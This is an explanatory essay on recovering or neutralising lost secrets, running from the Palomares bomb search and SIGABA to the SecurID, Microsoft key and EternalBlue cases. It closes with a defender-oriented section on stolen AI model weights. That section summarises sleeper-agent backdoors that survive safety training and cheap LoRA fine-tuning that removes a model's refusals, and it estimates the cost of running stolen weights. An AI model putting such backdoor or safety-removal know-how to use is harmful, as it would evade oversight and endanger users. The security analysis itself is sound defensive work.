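Francisco Simó Orts, a fisherman, had watched a large white parachute come down in the sea close to his boat. On 22 January he went aboard an American minesweeper, USS *Pinnacle*, and guided it to the spot by eye. Its sonar picked up two promising objects. The crew then took the ship away and asked him to find the place again, and the sonar picked up the same objects. A pharmacist and his assistant had also seen the parachute from the shore, and the bearings they gave passed through the same area.

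The Navy still took another 52 days to find the bomb. Sonar could detect an object but couldn't identify it, so crews had to go back and look at it or photograph it. The water at the fisherman's spot was more than 2,000 feet deep, far too deep for divers, and the bottom was full of steep canyons that interfered with the sonar. According to the main chart, some features might be half a mile out of place. Crews often couldn't get back to something they had detected the day before. The Defense Department had no trained unit for finding and raising objects from the ocean floor, so the Navy had to assemble one from warships, civilian contractors and experimental submarines.

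On 1 March the crew of one of these, a small research submarine called *Alvin*, saw a furrow in the seabed. Their battery ran low before they reached the end of it, and they needed eight more dives to find it again. On 15 March they backed down the furrow and found an object wrapped in a parachute, 2,550 feet down on a very steep slope.

The first attempt to raise the bomb failed when the lifting line broke, and the Navy lost sight of it for eight days. *Alvin* found it again on 2 April, 120 yards away at a depth of 2,800 feet. A larger submarine, *Aluminaut*, was strong enough to lift the bomb, but those in charge considered this too dangerous for the submarine and its crew. They instead used CURV, an unmanned vehicle whose control cable engineers had lengthened for the job. CURV attached two lines to the parachute, then became tangled in it while attaching a third. The team hauled up the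 bomb and the vehicle together and had the bomb aboard USS *Petrel* on 7 April, 80 days after the accident.

The sea operation cost $10.2 million, or about $126,000 a day, at 1966 prices. On 12 February an American transport aircraft bringing supplies to the site crashed near Granada, killing its entire crew. The crash was the deadliest part of the recovery, and a risk estimate that covered only the people in submarines would have left it out.

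### What an empty search tells the searcher

Searchers often divide an area into cells and estimate the chance that the object is in each one. If they search a cell and find nothing, they should lower the estimate for that cell and raise the others. The size of the change depends on how good the search was, because a quick look at a rocky seabed is weak evidence that the object isn't there.

Let *p* be the probability that the object is in a cell, and *d* the probability that a search of the cell would find it if it were there. The chance that the object is there and the search misses it is *p*(1 − *d*), and the chance that the search finds nothing is 1 − *pd*. Dividing the first by the second gives the cell's new probability after a failed search, *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*). The searcher also divides the old probability of every other cell by 1 − *pd*.

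Suppose three cells have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and a search of the first, with *d* = 0.7, finds nothing. Then 1 − *pd* is 1 − 0.28, or 0.72. The first cell falls to 0.12/0.72, or about 0.17, while the second rises to 0.35/0.72, or about 0.49, and the third to 0.25/0.72, or about 0.35. The searcher should now try the second cell. If that search also finds nothing, the probabilities change again.

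| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After an empty search of cell 1 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| After an empty search of cell 2 as well | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The third cell now looks the most likely, but searching it next may not give the best chance of success, which is *p* × *d*. If the third cell is in deep water and *d* there is only 0.3, that chance is 0.53 × 0.3, or 16 per cent. Searching the first cell again at *d* = 0.7 gives about 18 per cent, if the second search is independent of the first. If the cells take different amounts of time to search, the searcher should compare the chance of success per day.

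At Palomares the Navy's analysts calculated *d* for each area and called it the search effectiveness probability. By midnight on 14 March it was between 0.30 and 0.35 in the area around the fisherman's position, and between 0.82 and 0.86 in the next most important area. As an invented example, suppose the Navy had initially given the fisherman's area a probability of 0.50, the second area 0.20 and everywhere else 0.30. If it had searched only the first two areas, seven weeks without success would have cut the second area's probability to about 0.05 but left the fisherman's area at 0.50. The unsuccessful search gave the Navy little reason to doubt the account of the fisherman, Simó Orts, and *Alvin* found the bomb in his area on 15 March.

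The formula can mislead searchers if their estimates are bad. If each pass on land had a 50 per cent chance of finding the bomb, five independent passes would find it 97 per cent of the time. But if the bomb had been at the bottom of a mine shaft, men walking past the opening could have missed it every time. Inspecting the shafts separately was therefore worth more than a sixth pass over the fields.

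A record of *d* also helps an owner decide when to stop searching. The Chief of Naval Operations had ordered that enough records be kept to prove how thoroughly the Navy had searched, in case it never found the bomb. In Washington, a board with members from the military, the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission was preparing for a decision to end the search without success. It received a briefing on 16 March, just as news of *Alvin*'s find arrived.

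### Official silence and a visible search

The American government soon admitted that the bomber had carried nuclear weapons, but it didn't publicly acknowledge that one was missing until 2 March, more than six weeks after the accident. By then hundreds of men had been walking the fields in lines, and warships were keeping fishermen away from some of their usual waters. A Soviet intelligence-gathering trawler watched the search at sea for 12 days. The secrecy can't have hidden much from the Soviet Union, but it left the villagers and the Spanish public guessing.

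According to Place and colleagues, politics also prevented the clean-up teams from strictly controlling entry to the contaminated area or putting up warning signs. They add that radiation levels in most of the area were too low to require these measures. That may be right, but a farmer who sees men in masks and no signs has little reason to believe official reassurances.

The Soviet government used the accident for propaganda. On 16 February it gave the American ambassador in Moscow a note claiming that the United States had violated the 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests. Some foreign news media described Spain's Mediterranean coast as a dangerous wasteland, a serious matter for a country that depended on tourists. On 8 March the American ambassador to Spain and the Spanish information minister went swimming near Palomares in front of photographers to show that the water was safe.

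After *Alvin* found the bomb, the Soviet government demanded that an international commission verify its recovery. The United States refused, to protect the bomb's secrets, but let photographers take pictures of the bomb on the *Petrel*'s deck with Spanish officials beside it. The pictures were among the first published of an American hydrogen bomb, according to Brookings' *The Palomares Broken Arrow, January 1966*. Presumably the United States decided that people wouldn't otherwise believe it had the bomb.

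The harm done by the silence is hard to separate from the harm done by the accident itself, because the contamination would have frightened people however candid the government had been. But the government could have confirmed that it was looking for a bomb while keeping the exact location and the bomb's design secret. It would then at least have had a believable answer to the rumours.

Relations with the Spanish government held up fairly well. A 1954 agreement already made the Americans responsible for removing a crashed military aircraft and the Spanish responsible for guarding the site, so the two governments didn't have to negotiate this on the first day. Spanish police reached the wreckage first and stayed throughout the operation, and Spanish patrol boats helped at sea. But the Spanish government moved quickly to restrict similar American flights. It also used the accident for leverage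 when the two countries renegotiated the use of bases in 1968, though Place and colleagues doubt that this changed the outcome much.

The United States shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation home from Spain, according to a Defense Department summary reproduced in *The Broken Arrow Project*. Although all four bombs were recovered, some plutonium remained, and in 2015 the two governments signed a statement of intent to clean up further.

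### The cipher machine at Colmar

In February 1945 an American infantry division moved into Colmar, a French town. German troops had left days before and were still about four miles away. On 5 February soldiers left a truck unguarded in the street overnight, and by morning somebody had stolen it. A locked safe in the truck held a SIGABA, the machine that the United States used for its most secret messages.

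*The Colmar Incident*, an account released by NSA, describes the search. On the day the soldiers discovered the theft, the American command in Paris told its forces to stop using several cipher systems. General Eisenhower gave the search top priority, and units had to check the serial number of every truck of the same type. They found six trucks in the hands of the wrong units, which suggested an ordinary explanation for the theft. The Americans described the truck and the safes to the French police but did not tell them what was inside, so the police could help without learning the secret or spreading word of its value.

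On 9 March searchers found the truck abandoned in a wood. That afternoon, French intelligence officers found the SIGABA in its safe at the bottom of a small river. A second safe, with the machine's rotors and instructions, lay nearby, and searchers recovered it on 20 March. An officer who had worked on the case later recalled that two French peasants had told investigators where to look. Their friend, a farmer, had apparently taken the truck to move his furniture and did not know what the safes contained. No written record confirms this story, and the Americans never questioned the farmer.

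Recovering an object can be dangerous. Intelligence officers in Paris watched technicians try to cut open the second safe, but the torch ran out of oxygen after about two inches. When somebody finally opened it, they found two incendiary bombs and blocks of TNT, wired to detonators. The explosives were there so that soldiers could destroy the cipher machine before an enemy captured it.

### A drone in Iran and a fighter on the seabed

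Iran certainly knew what it had when it obtained the American RQ-170 drone in December 2011, whereas the holder at Colmar probably didn't. According to press reports at the time, American officials considered sending a team to recover or destroy the drone but decided that the risk of a wider conflict was too great. President Obama then said publicly that the United States had asked for it back, and Iran refused. The request was unlikely to succeed, but it revealed little because Iran was already showing the drone on television.

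Iran claimed to have extracted all the data from the captured RQ-170 drone within months and to have built a copy by 2014, according to Al Majalla's *Why the US is asking Lebanon for its bomb back*. In 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that Israeli officials described as based on the RQ-170. Iranian engineers therefore probably copied at least the shape, but this is little evidence of whether they read the stored data. Iran would have had reason to claim success whether or not they had.

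Salvage is a much easier choice when nobody else has the object yet. On 24 January 2022 an American F-35C, a stealth fighter, hit the deck of the aircraft carrier USS *Carl Vinson* while landing and fell into the South China Sea. The accident injured seven sailors. The Navy said publicly that it planned to recover the aircraft. On 2 March it raised the aircraft from about 12,400 feet using CURV-21, a successor to the vehicle that had raised the Palomares bomb.

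The F-35C had sunk more than four times as deep as that bomb, but the recovery took less than half as long. The Navy knew where the aircraft had gone into the water and by then had equipment and a salvage organisation ready for such work. Keeping the attempt secret would have achieved little, since thousands of sailors knew about the crash and China could watch any ship that stopped over the wreck.

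### The unexploded bomb in Beirut

On 23 November 2025 Israel killed Hezbollah's military chief in Beirut with American-made GBU-39 guided bombs, one of which reportedly failed to explode. News organisations then reported that the United States had urgently asked Lebanon to hand over the unexploded bomb, fearing that Russia or China might obtain it.

The reported US request for Lebanon to return an unexploded Israeli GBU-39 bomb is plausible, but the public evidence for it is weak. Kurdistan24's *U.S. Asks Lebanon to Return Undetonated Israeli GBU-39 Bomb* cites Lebanese media and The Jerusalem Post. The Jerusalem Post's *US asks Lebanon to return undetonated GBU-39 bomb* attributes the request to a "report" in its headline. Jacobs (2025), in *US calls on Lebanon to return unexploded bomb*, traces it to Lebanese reports that cited Israeli media and Hezbollah's television station, Al-Manar.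 These outlets may all be repeating one claim. According to early accounts, including Washington Examiner's *US asks Lebanon to return Israeli bomb*, the Lebanese government had not replied.

Al Majalla treats the request as fact and calls the failed bomb a potential "strategic catastrophe". The article points to the bomb's classified explosive and its encrypted satellite navigation, which resists jamming. An adversary could learn from both. But air forces use many bombs of this kind and some will always fail to explode, so recovering one, as with a mass-produced drone, won't protect the design for long. A quiet request still makes sense if it does little political harm. In Lebanon it might do a lot, because handing over the bomb could anger Hezbollah while Washington wants the government to disarm the group.

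Similar bombs turned up in 2026. On 11 March the Lebanese army announced that it had removed an unexploded guided bomb from a building in Beirut and would dismantle it at a secure site, according to LBCI's *Lebanese Army removes unexploded guided bomb from Aisha Bakkar building in Beirut* (2026). The army's statement *تفكيك قنبلة طيران موجّهة غير منفجرة من مخلفات العدوان الإسرائيلي* (2026) reports that it dealt with another in the city's southern suburbs on 7 June. Neither announcement mentions an American request. Disposal by the local army may suit everyone if the owner trusts that army not to let anyone study the parts.

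A Russian report that an American GBU-39 bomb fell in Iran without exploding deserves less weight. News.ru's *Американские пилоты «потеряли» бомбу в Иране* relays the claim from a newspaper and offers only guesses about why the bomb failed. It also lists 93 kilograms of explosive, compared with 37 pounds (about 17 kilograms) in Al Majalla's account.

### What recovery cannot settle

Getting an object back doesn't show whether somebody examined or copied it first. China returned the EP-3 in pieces three months after it landed on Hainan, which gave China ample time to study it. During the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011, American forces blew up a crashed stealth helicopter, but the tail survived and Pakistan later returned it. Al Majalla says Pakistani forces had let Chinese engineers inspect the wreckage first, which Pakistan denied at the time. Examining the returned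 tail could hardly have settled the question, since people can photograph and measure an object without leaving a mark.

Inspectors can look for broken seals, tool marks or missing parts. If they find nothing, the search formula can be used to calculate the remaining chance of tampering. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 30 per cent chance that an adversary opened the object, and that an inspection would detect this 60 per cent of the time. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance falls to 0.3 × 0.4/(1 − 0.18), or about 15 per cent. If the concern is instead a copied computer file, which an inspection would detect only 5 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 29 per cent. An owner may therefore reasonably trust an unbroken seal on a mechanical device, but a laptop that looks untouched is almost no evidence that its files weren't copied.

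At Colmar, the investigators concluded that there had been no compromise because the settings on the safes had not changed and they saw no sign that anyone had tried to open them. Mud and water had made it virtually impossible to check for fingerprints. Under the later Air Force rules for lost keys, a month out of secure custody would probably have led to a ruling of "compromise". The investigators were still probably right. NSA's *A CBI SIGABA Near-Miss* (2018) finds no credible evidence that any country broke SIGABA during the war. But the Americans did not have to rely on that judgement to protect their messages, because they had stopped using the affected ciphers a month before they found the safe.

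## Replacing stolen keys and repairing exposed weaknesses

An owner that can't recover a secret may still be able to make it less useful to a thief. The owner can replace a stolen key, and if the secret is a way of breaking into a computer, someone can repair the flaw it exploits. Neither remedy requires the owner to know who the thief is. But they don't undo what the thief has already done, and both can take months when many people have to act.

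### How to replace a key

Replacing a stolen key begins when the authority that manages it declares it compromised and tells everyone who holds it. The announcement must be sent by a route that doesn't depend on the stolen key. Recipients also need a way to verify it, because an adversary could send a false order to switch to a key the adversary already knows.

The holders then change to a new key. They can do this quickly if they have a spare, but a spare kept in the same safe as the old key may have been stolen with it. Sending the new key encrypted under the old one is a serious mistake, because anyone who stole the old key and intercepts the message can decrypt the new key and keep reading their messages.

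The authority also has to withdraw the old key, so that people stop using it and machines stop accepting it. Withdrawal is unpopular because anyone who missed the announcement, such as a ship with a broken radio, loses contact. But a thief can still get in with the old key for as long as the network accepts both.

Finally, the owner has to review what the old key protected. If the key encrypted messages, the review includes messages sent before the theft, because an adversary may have recorded them in the hope of getting the key later. If the key only gave access to accounts, the review can start from the earliest date the thief could have copied the key.

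Replacing a key doesn't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. American codebreakers worked until 1980 on Soviet telegrams from the 1940s, which they could partly read because the Soviet Union had used some key pages twice. Soviet agents reported the codebreaking within a few years, so Moscow could correct its procedures but couldn't take back the telegrams. Many modern systems reduce this problem by creating a temporary key for each conversation and then erasing it, so someone who later steals the long-term key can't use it to read old recordings.

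### The German navy's faith in Enigma

The German navy could have replaced its Enigma cipher during the Second World War, but its investigators repeatedly concluded that it didn't need to. Enigma machines scrambled letters with a set of rotors, which operators arranged according to printed lists of daily settings. A captured list was useful only until it ran out, but captured machines and codebooks stayed useful longer because they helped British codebreakers at Bletchley Park work out later settings.

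On 9 May 1941 the British corvette HMS *Aubrietia* used depth charges to force the German submarine U-110 to the surface in the North Atlantic. The crew abandoned the submarine, expecting it to sink, and a boarding party from the destroyer HMS *Bulldog* removed an Enigma machine and cipher papers. The British hurried the survivors below decks so they wouldn't see the boarding. The submarine sank under tow the next day, which made the secret easier to keep, and the British did not reveal the capture until long after the war.

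The US Navy captured the German submarine U-505 off West Africa on 4 June 1944 and towed it to Bermuda. If the German navy had learned that the submarine had been captured and not sunk, it would have had good reason to change its ciphers. The secret was hard to keep because about 3,000 American sailors knew it. The Navy ordered them to say nothing and held the German crew in Louisiana, apart from other prisoners and without letting them write home.

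The German navy had other reasons for suspicion. It opened an inquiry after British warships found several of its supply ships within a few weeks in the summer of 1941. In August 1943 German military intelligence passed on a report from Switzerland that the Allies were reading orders to U-boats. Each time, the navy's communications service blamed other causes, partly because its investigators thought Enigma had far too many possible settings for anyone to try. Admiral Erhard Maertens, who ran the service for much of this period, was also responsible for the ciphers he was investigating.

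On 1 February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic U-boats an Enigma with a fourth rotor, although it had found no compromise. Bletchley Park could read almost none of their traffic for the next ten months, which shows what the navy could have achieved with such changes. The British could read the traffic again that December with the help of codebooks from another submarine, U-559, where two British sailors had drowned retrieving material.

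Changing only the daily settings would have harmed the Allies much less, because they had methods for working out new settings on the same machine. An owner therefore has to replace more than the key if the adversary can get the next one in the same way.

### RSA's SecurID tokens

In 2011 hackers stole data about SecurID, a login device, or token, made by RSA, an American security company owned by EMC. The token shows a number that changes about once a minute, calculated from the time and a secret value, or seed, stored inside it. A server with the same seed does the same calculation to check that the person logging in has the token. A thief with the seed can produce the right number without the token, but normally still needs the user's PIN and has to work out which seed belongs to which person.

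RSA said publicly only that the thieves had extracted "certain information" related to SecurID. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private experts that studied major cyber incidents, says in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the thieves stole the secret keys used to generate the login codes.

RSA caught the attack in progress and announced it on 17 March 2011, according to executive chairman Coviello's *Written Testimony* (2011) to a House committee. RSA thought the thieves were after defence secrets, so it replaced defence customers' tokens first. On 2 June, it confirmed that somebody had used the stolen data in an attack on the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, which said it had stopped the attack. RSA then offered replacements more widely in an open letter, printed in full in Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID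 tokens following corporate hack attacks* (2011).

In its letter, RSA offered new tokens mainly to companies protecting designs and internal networks. It offered extra checks for risky logins to businesses with large, scattered groups of users, such as banks' online customers. The headline of Treasury & Risk's *RSA to replace security tokens after data breach* (2011) therefore overstates the offer. A spokeswoman told the magazine that about 40 million tokens were in use. RSA doesn't seem to have published the number it replaced, so 40 million is an upper limit on replacements.

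The United States could send new keys to existing machines, and it replaced almost all the keys exposed on Hainan within 15 hours. RSA and its customers had to give each user a new physical token. Lockheed Martin needed two weeks to replace 45,000 tokens under emergency conditions, according to IEEE Spectrum's *RSA tries to quell customer anger by offering new security tokens*.

Estimates of the cost vary with what they include. An analyst quoted in eWEEK's *RSA will replace SecurID tokens in response to Lockheed Martin attack* put it at $1.30 per token, or $52 million for all 40 million tokens. EMC reported costs of $66.3 million for April to June 2011 and held a reserve of $81.3 million at the end of June. It expected the reserve to cover the remaining work, most of which it planned to finish by the end of the year, according to Computerworld's *EMC expects RSA breach cost US$81.3 million*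 (2011). EMC's two figures probably overlap, so adding them would overstate the cost.

The reserve also turned out to be too large. StorageNewsletter's *EMC* (2012) shows that the company later released part of it, equal to about 0.1 per cent of an expected $22 billion in revenue, or very roughly $22 million. These figures exclude what customers spent handing out new tokens.

RSA left many customers to decide whether they needed replacement tokens but did not give them the facts to do so. *RSA Breach Fallout* (2011), a blog post written days before the June letter, criticised the company for this secrecy. The criticism seems fair, since customers should replace their tokens if they know the seeds were stolen, but could reasonably wait if they hear only that a system may be less effective.

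Sam Curry, RSA's chief technology officer at the time, later said in Cybereason's podcast *RSA Breach* that the stolen file was encrypted, and that RSA concluded in October 2011 that the thieves probably never had the key. A second attack, about five weeks after the first, had apparently been an attempt to get it. Curry said RSA decided not to tell anyone because its customers had already replaced what they needed to. He has an interest in this version of events, and it is hard to reconcile with RSA's own confirmation that the stolen data played a part in the Lockheed Martin attack.

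Even if Curry is right, RSA was right to replace the tokens in June, because it couldn't then rule out a compromise. An $81 million programme that could prevent a hypothetical $1 billion of harm is worthwhile if the chance of compromise is more than about 8 per cent.

### Microsoft's signing key

Security researchers link the RSA theft to a Chinese hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558. In May and June 2023 the same group used a stolen Microsoft key to read email at the US State and Commerce Departments and elsewhere. When a person logs in to a Microsoft service, an identity system issues a pass, a small piece of data signed with a secret key. The mail system checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Anyone who has the signing key can make passes for other people's mailboxes without their passwords.

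Microsoft created the stolen key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand, but stopped altogether in 2021 after the process caused a major outage. No alarm warned staff that the key was getting old. The key should have opened only consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made some business and government systems accept it too. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the key and the flaw together let the hackers into essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. They entered accounts at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts.

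Routine replacement would have limited the damage even if nobody noticed the theft. If an owner changes a key every *T* days and a thief copies it at a random moment, the copy works for an average of *T*/2 days. With the monthly changes that the Board suggests, that is about 15 days, unless the thief can keep stealing the new keys.

The State Department detected the intrusion on 15 June 2023 and alerted Microsoft the next day. Its security staff had written their own alarm for unusual mailbox access, using a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid extra. The Board says that Microsoft revoked the stolen key on 24 June but discovered the key's role on 26 June, and doesn't explain how the revocation could have come first. To complete the revocation, Microsoft also had to clear records of earlier approvals from other systems, because passes made with the key might otherwise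 have kept working.

By 3 July Microsoft had also repaired the flaw, replaced other signing keys and begun issuing new ones from a system it considered safer. The hackers almost immediately began sending deceptive emails to get back into the same mailboxes, which was good evidence that they had lost their access. They also kept trying to use the disabled key. Microsoft no longer signed anything with it, so any new pass with that signature had to be a forgery, and investigators could use the attempts to trace the group's activity.

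Replacing the key could not recover the roughly 60,000 emails that the hackers had already downloaded from the State Department. Missing logs also made it hard to establish what had happened earlier. Microsoft dated the start of the intrusion to 15 May, but it usually kept logs for 30 days, so the intrusion may have begun earlier. The Commerce Department hadn't paid for detailed logging and couldn't get detailed logs for the period before Microsoft switched it on.

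### A theft that nobody explained

Microsoft investigated 46 theories about how the hackers had got the key, including a dishonest employee and a quantum computer. On 6 September 2023 it wrote that a signing system had crashed in April 2021, and that a file recording the state of the crashed program had wrongly included the key. It said staff had moved the file to a less protected network, where the hackers probably obtained it through an engineer's account.

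Soon afterwards, Microsoft realised that it had never found a crash file containing the key. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board this in November, but did not correct its public account until 12 March 2024, more than six months after publishing it and after repeated questions from the Board about a correction. Early in the review, Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material", and the Board disagreed.

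The Board is right, because the cause of a theft determines whether new keys are safer than the old one. If the key leaked through a crash file, Microsoft could find other such files and stop staff from moving them, but if it leaked in some unknown way, the hackers might use the same way again. Customers who believed the September account had reason to think Microsoft had found and closed the gap. When the Board finished its report in March 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. Its leading theory was that operational errors had let the key leave the protected system, but it had no evidence of the key being moved. No one had established whether the hackers had taken other keys, either.

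Microsoft could still limit the damage from another theft. The Board recommends separate keys for separate customers, so that one stolen key opens fewer accounts. It also describes a system in which the provider records every pass it issues and rejects any that isn't on the list. A thief with a working key would then also have to get a false entry into the list. Google relies on this method where it can. So that a future theft is less likely to go unexplained, the Board wants providers to keep access logs for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires.

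### EternalBlue and the warning to Microsoft

A stolen exploit (a tool for breaking into computers) depends on a flaw in somebody else's software. The National Security Agency used EternalBlue, a Windows exploit, for more than five years. *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post report in the Daily Herald, quotes a former employee who compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". Some officials had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to tell Microsoft about, but the agency kept it secret.

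That choice became much harder to defend once the agency lost control of the tool. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. According to a former senior official, the Obama administration judged that the exposed tools had lost much of their intelligence value and decided the NSA should alert the affected companies. The agency eventually warned Microsoft about EternalBlue, which allowed the company to prepare a patch.

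| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases the patch |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry, a program that uses EternalBlue to spread, begins locking computers and demanding ransom |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya, a destructive program that also uses EternalBlue, starts to spread from Ukraine |

Computer owners therefore had 31 days to install the patch before the tool became public, and 59 days before the WannaCry attack. The attack still hit more than 300,000 computers in at least 150 countries, according to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*. Victims included British hospitals, Russia's interior ministry and Brazilian tax offices.

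Many owners had not installed the patch. Some didn't know it was urgent, some wanted to check first that it wouldn't break other software, and some ran machines that nobody was maintaining. Microsoft had stopped general support for Windows XP in 2014 and didn't offer a public patch for it until after WannaCry struck.

Partial patching can slow a self-spreading program without stopping it. If each infected computer would infect *R* others with no patches installed, it will infect about *R*(1 − *c*) when a share *c* of computers, spread evenly, have the patch. If *R* is 10, for example, and 80 per cent of computers are patched, each infected one still infects two others, so the outbreak grows. It shrinks only if more than 90 per cent have the patch. Real networks are less even, and one office full of old, unpatched machines can suffer badly while the rest of the country is safe.

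Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, told the Post that the NSA's warning to Microsoft had worked, but that no senior official had told the public how serious the flaw was. His criticism is persuasive for the period after 14 March, when the patch came out, because an official could then have urged people to install it without describing the stolen tool. An earlier public warning would have pointed attackers to a flaw that owners couldn't yet repair.

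Other critics thought the NSA should have told Microsoft about the flaw years earlier. Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the agency's deputy director, replied that disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament". But this choice concerned one unusually dangerous flaw, and the agency could have given more weight to the chance of losing the tool. If the Shadow Brokers had published it before Microsoft had a patch ready, the harm would probably have been much greater.

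Fortune (2017) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the loss to the theft of Tomahawk missiles. The comparison conveys the danger but omits the remedy. A patch stops every copy of an exploit, including the NSA's own, from working on computers that have installed it. Unpatched computers can stay exposed for years. In May 2019, *Microsoft sounded alarm two years ago about NSA hacking tool* (Shen, 2019) reported that many American school systems had still not heeded the warning. The article also cites a New York Times report, later disputed, that EternalBlue was a key part of an attack on Baltimore's city government.

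### What the stolen secret still needs

Replacement and repair work when the stolen secret needs something that the thief doesn't control and the defenders can change.

| Stolen secret | What it needed in order to work | Who could change that |
|---|---|---|
| Enigma settings and codebooks | German radio operators who kept using the same system | The German navy |
| SecurID seeds | Servers that accepted codes from the old tokens | RSA and its customers |
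| Microsoft's signing key | Microsoft services that trusted its signature | Microsoft |
| EternalBlue | Windows computers with the flaw | Microsoft, and then each computer's owner |

The speed of the remedy depends largely on how many people have to cooperate. Microsoft could reject its own key within days of the State Department's call, but RSA needed its customers to hand out new devices. The NSA had the least control, since it could only warn Microsoft, which depended on millions of computer owners to install the fix. The owner of a secret should therefore find out before a theft who would have to act and how to reach them.

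If a thief has a readable copy of a model's weights, the owner cannot change anything to disable it, so training a replacement would not stop the stolen model from working.

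## What can be done after model weights are stolen

A developer can't recall, patch or switch off a stolen copy of its model. If it fixes a fault, the fix reaches only the copies it controls. If the developer's software has an expiry date, the thief can run the weights in a program without one. A court can order the thief to delete the file, but nobody can confirm that no other copies remain.

Paying a ransom has the same weakness. In the second quarter of 2026, Google's threat researchers saw several extortion operations in which criminals stole AI models, source code and research and threatened to publish them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. Paying may delay publication, but the company should plan as if the criminals still have the file.

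### When outsiders get access but not the weights

According to news reports in April 2026, a small group of outsiders had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding software flaws. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems. The outsiders could send requests to the model, but the weights stayed with Anthropic, so the company could cut off their access and study any records of their requests.

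Withdrawing access stops outsiders from asking the model anything new, but they keep what they have already learned, which may include a software flaw or answers for training an imitation. A thief who has the weights can keep querying the model for years. After an intrusion, the developer therefore needs to find out quickly whether the intruder copied the model or only used it.

### The first response

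The developer should first stop any copying still going on. Staff can cut the affected servers off from the network but leave them switched on, because their working memory may contain the intruder's programs, and its contents are lost when the power goes off. They should also close the ordinary routes an intruder could use for downloads, even if this inconveniences customers.

Interrupting a theft is worthwhile, but the thief may still be able to use an incomplete file. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed layers from public models and repaired the damage with a small amount of training. They could remove up to about half the layers before the models' scores on question-answering tests fell sharply. A thief who misses other parts of the file may have more trouble, so investigators should establish which parts left the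 network as well as how many gigabytes.

The developer also has to preserve its logs, which means turning off the automatic deletion of old records that many systems perform. Investigators can expose secrets if they send the evidence to an outside AI service for analysis. After its breach in July 2026, Hugging Face used an open model on its own machines so that the attacker's data and the credentials in it stayed inside the company, according to a passage quoted in the comments on its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

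Investigators next need to find out which model was stolen and which copy of it the thief took. Developers often keep several versions of a model, including some from before they trained it to refuse dangerous requests, and a thief who takes one of those has no safeguards to remove. The thief may also have taken the copy from another company's computers. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes how researchers at Wiz, a security company, reached customers' private models and data at Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP, and reported the weaknesses to all three.

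Exposed credentials need replacing at the same time, because thieves use them quickly. Wiz traced two cases of criminals stealing companies' keys for AI services, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). In both, somebody tested the key within 30 minutes. In one case, heavy use began on the fourth day, with about 800,000 requests in 30 hours. In the other, the key turned up in an apparent resale operation after seven days. Replacing the keys within a day would have prevented nearly all the misuse, though not the initial tests.

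Deleting an exposed key from a web page isn't enough. KrebsOnSecurity reported that when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team about the key on GitHub, the page containing it disappeared within hours. But anyone who had already copied the key could have kept using it until xAI disabled it.

### Checking the copies that remain

An intruder who can read a model may also be able to change it. In 2023 the security company Lasso found more than 1,500 exposed access tokens for Hugging Face, 655 of which let the holder modify files, according to TechRadar's *Millions of Meta LLama AI platform users could be at risk*. Some of the tokens belonged to Meta and other organisations whose models people had downloaded millions of times.

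The usual way to check whether an intruder altered the weights is a cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from the whole file. Changing even one weight gives a different hash. The developer has to record the correct hash before the intrusion and keep it where the intruder can't change it. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since then, but it can't show that the training data was clean.

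Testing the model's behaviour is a poor substitute for checking the hash of its weights. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. An examiner who didn't know the trigger could easily run thousands of tests without finding it. If the hash doesn't match, the developer should restore a clean copy and keep the altered one as evidence.

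### What the thief can do with the file

To run a model at a practical speed, the thief needs enough chip memory to hold the weights. Nvidia's H200, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes. Some public models are also very large. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

| Parameters | At one byte each | At half a byte each |
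|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1 terabyte, at least 8 chips | 500 gigabytes, at least 4 chips |
| 2.8 trillion | 2.8 terabytes, at least 20 chips | 1.4 terabytes, at least 10 chips |

These are minimum numbers, because the chips also need memory for the text they are processing. Chips usually come in servers of eight, so 24 should be enough for the largest case in the table. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, running all 24 for 30 days would cost about $52,000. A criminal group with a profitable use for the model could afford this, though serving many users at once would cost more.

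The model's safeguards are unlikely to stop a thief from misusing it. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes retraining Meta's model on a single chip for less than $200, until it refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests. Retraining the largest models of 2026 this way takes more hardware, but it doesn't require repeating the original training.

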